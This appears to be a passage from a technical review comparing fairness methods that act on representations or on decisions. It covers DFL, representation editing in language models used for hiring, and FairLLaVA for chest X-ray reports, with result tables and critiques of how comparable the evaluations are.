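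The next table shows part of the main comparison, which uses the biographies and tweets from earlier studies. Gaps, in percentage points, combine the differences in true positive rates across classes. DiffMCDP penalises a smooth version of the largest difference between the groups' score distributions.

| Method | Acts on | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Gap | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
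| Ordinary training | – | 79.8 | 15.6 | 71.2 | 39.0 |
| Adversary that receives the predictions | Decision | 77.5 | 13.5 | 71.0 | 30.4 |
| DiffMCDP | Decision | 75.2 | 10.0 | 68.6 | 16.0 |
| R-LACE | Hidden layer, after training | 77.2 | 13.2 | 72.8 | 15.2 |
| LAFTR | Hidden layer | 78.8 | 12.4 | 73.4 | 12.8 |
| CFair | Hidden layer | 78.4 | 8.9 | 75.0 | 11.9 |
| DFL | Hidden layer | 77.9 | 9.0 | 74.6 | 10.5 |

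Methods that train the encoder to hide the attribute did best, with CFair and DFL close together. R-LACE, which edits the pretrained representations instead, did less well on the biographies. It hides gender overall, not within each profession, where this gap is measured.

The comparison with methods that constrain decisions is much less reliable. LAFTR and CFair used the same type of encoder as DFL, but the decision-level methods kept the settings from their published code. On a bank marketing dataset, all four decision-level methods were about 60 percent accurate, compared with 90.7 percent for ordinary training. Predicting that every customer would decline the bank's offer would have been about 88 percent accurate. The low accuracies are therefore probably due to how the methods were set up rather than to constraining decisions.

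Shi and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their experiment on the biographies by applying the same penalty, distance covariance, to either the representation or the head's output and keeping everything else fixed. The last column gives the largest difference between the groups' score distributions at any threshold. The bottom two rows come from a separate test with a stronger representation penalty.

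| Penalty on | Accuracy (%) | True positive gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 77.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Output | 64.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Representation, stronger penalty | 62.3 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Representation, strongest penalty | 48.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

At the same weight, accuracy was 13 points higher with the representation penalty than with the output penalty. But the output penalty left a much smaller gap in true positive rates, so the same weight evidently had a stronger effect when applied to outputs. When a stronger representation penalty lowered accuracy to 62.3 percent, the gap was still 8.8 points. At roughly that accuracy, the output penalty gave a smaller gap in true positive rates, while the representation penalty gave more similar scores.

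The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the separate test also rewarded representations for carrying information about profession. More importantly, the comparison did not include a weaker output penalty. A developer would need to know whether one would have matched the representation penalty at 78 percent accuracy or fallen well short of it.

### Replacing the head

DFL shows its intended advantage when someone else trains the head. Shi and colleagues froze the encoder, discarded the head and trained a new one without a fairness penalty. All gaps in the table are in percentage points.

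| Dataset | True positive gap: ordinary training | DFL, original head | DFL, new head | Score gap: ordinary training | DFL, original head | DFL, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Bank marketing | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Biographies | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Tweets | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
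| Photographs (wavy hair) | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 48.1 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

Large gains from DFL mostly remained with the new head, but small ones sometimes disappeared. For example, the true positive gap on the bank data and the score gap on the biographies were both slightly larger with the new head than after ordinary training.

Most of the improvement persisted with a new head in Shi and colleagues' test, whereas most of the bias returned in Orgad and colleagues' experiment on the biographies. Orgad and colleagues had trained their networks on balanced data, with no penalty on the representation. This difference supports cleaning the representation when others will train the head. However, Shi and colleagues tested only DFL, and an encoder trained with a penalty on decisions might also have kept some of its advantage. Their new heads also predicted the same labels as the old ones, so the test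 does not cover a bank that uses the representations for a different task.

Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on how unfair a new head can be. If the groups make up shares p and q of the population, the difference between their mean scores is at most

M / (2pq) × √(distance covariance),

where M limits how sharply the head's score can respond to small changes in the representation. For groups of equal size, the factor 1/(2pq) is 2. If one group makes up only 5 percent of the population, it is about 10.5, so the guarantee is five times weaker. Accept-or-reject decisions need an additional term, because similar scores do not guarantee similar decisions.

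### Large pretrained models

Retraining a large language model to make it fairer can be expensive, so editing its representations is an attractive alternative. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied language models that screen job applicants. Written instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company. Neutralising the directions that represent race and gender inside the models reduced bias much more reliably.

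This is evidence that editing works better than prompting, but editing was not compared with fairness training.

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, compared a representational method with other kinds of training. They adapted a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. During fine-tuning, a small classifier learned to predict each patient's race, age group and gender from the model's middle layer, and a penalty on mutual information discouraged the model from keeping the features the classifier used. They froze the language model's original weights and trained small add-ons to save computation.

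The table shows how well each model's reports matched radiologists' reports, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. LLaVA-Rad is a similar model without fairness training.

| Method | Acts on | Overall score | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | – | 29.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Reweighting | Errors, through the loss | 20.8 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
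| Resampling | Errors, through the loss | 25.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial classifier | Hidden layer | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| FairLLaVA | Hidden layer | 28.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

FairLLaVA narrowed all three gaps and lost little quality. The adversarial classifier left even smaller age differences, but its reports were poor for everyone. Bhosale and colleagues blame the use of a pretrained classifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because using a pretrained classifier in FairLLaVA reduced the overall score only from 28.5 to 27.2 in a separate test that targeted only age.

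Reweighting and resampling are weak forms of fairness training. They gave more weight to groups with fewer patients, regardless of how well the model performed for them. White patients were the largest racial group in these data, but several models wrote worse reports for them than for Black patients, so giving white patients less weight was unlikely to help. Han, Baldwin and Cohn had also found that balancing the overall numbers of men and women hardly changed the gaps between them.

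None of the alternatives directly penalised differences in performance between groups. A developer can do this even for a model that writes text, by computing the average loss on each group's reports and penalising the difference, as Shen and colleagues' group-specific loss does for classifiers. Until someone compares FairLLaVA with such a penalty, its results suggest only that cleaning the representation works better than the weaker forms of fairness training.

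The size of FairLLaVA's advantage is also uncertain. On another score, which counts clinically significant errors, the race gap widened from 8.0 to 10.0 points, although the age gap narrowed from 16.9 to 12.3. Some groups are small (one breakdown of the data has only 51 test samples from Hispanic patients), and the gap depends only on the best-served and worst-served groups.

Bhosale and colleagues summarise their results by dividing the overall score by one plus the gap, which makes the uncertainty worse. A model with a score of 30 gets 20 if its gap is 0.5 points and 12 if its gap is 1.5, so a one-point increase in the gap that could be due to chance lowers the result by two-fifths. Their confidence intervals for this measure are wide.
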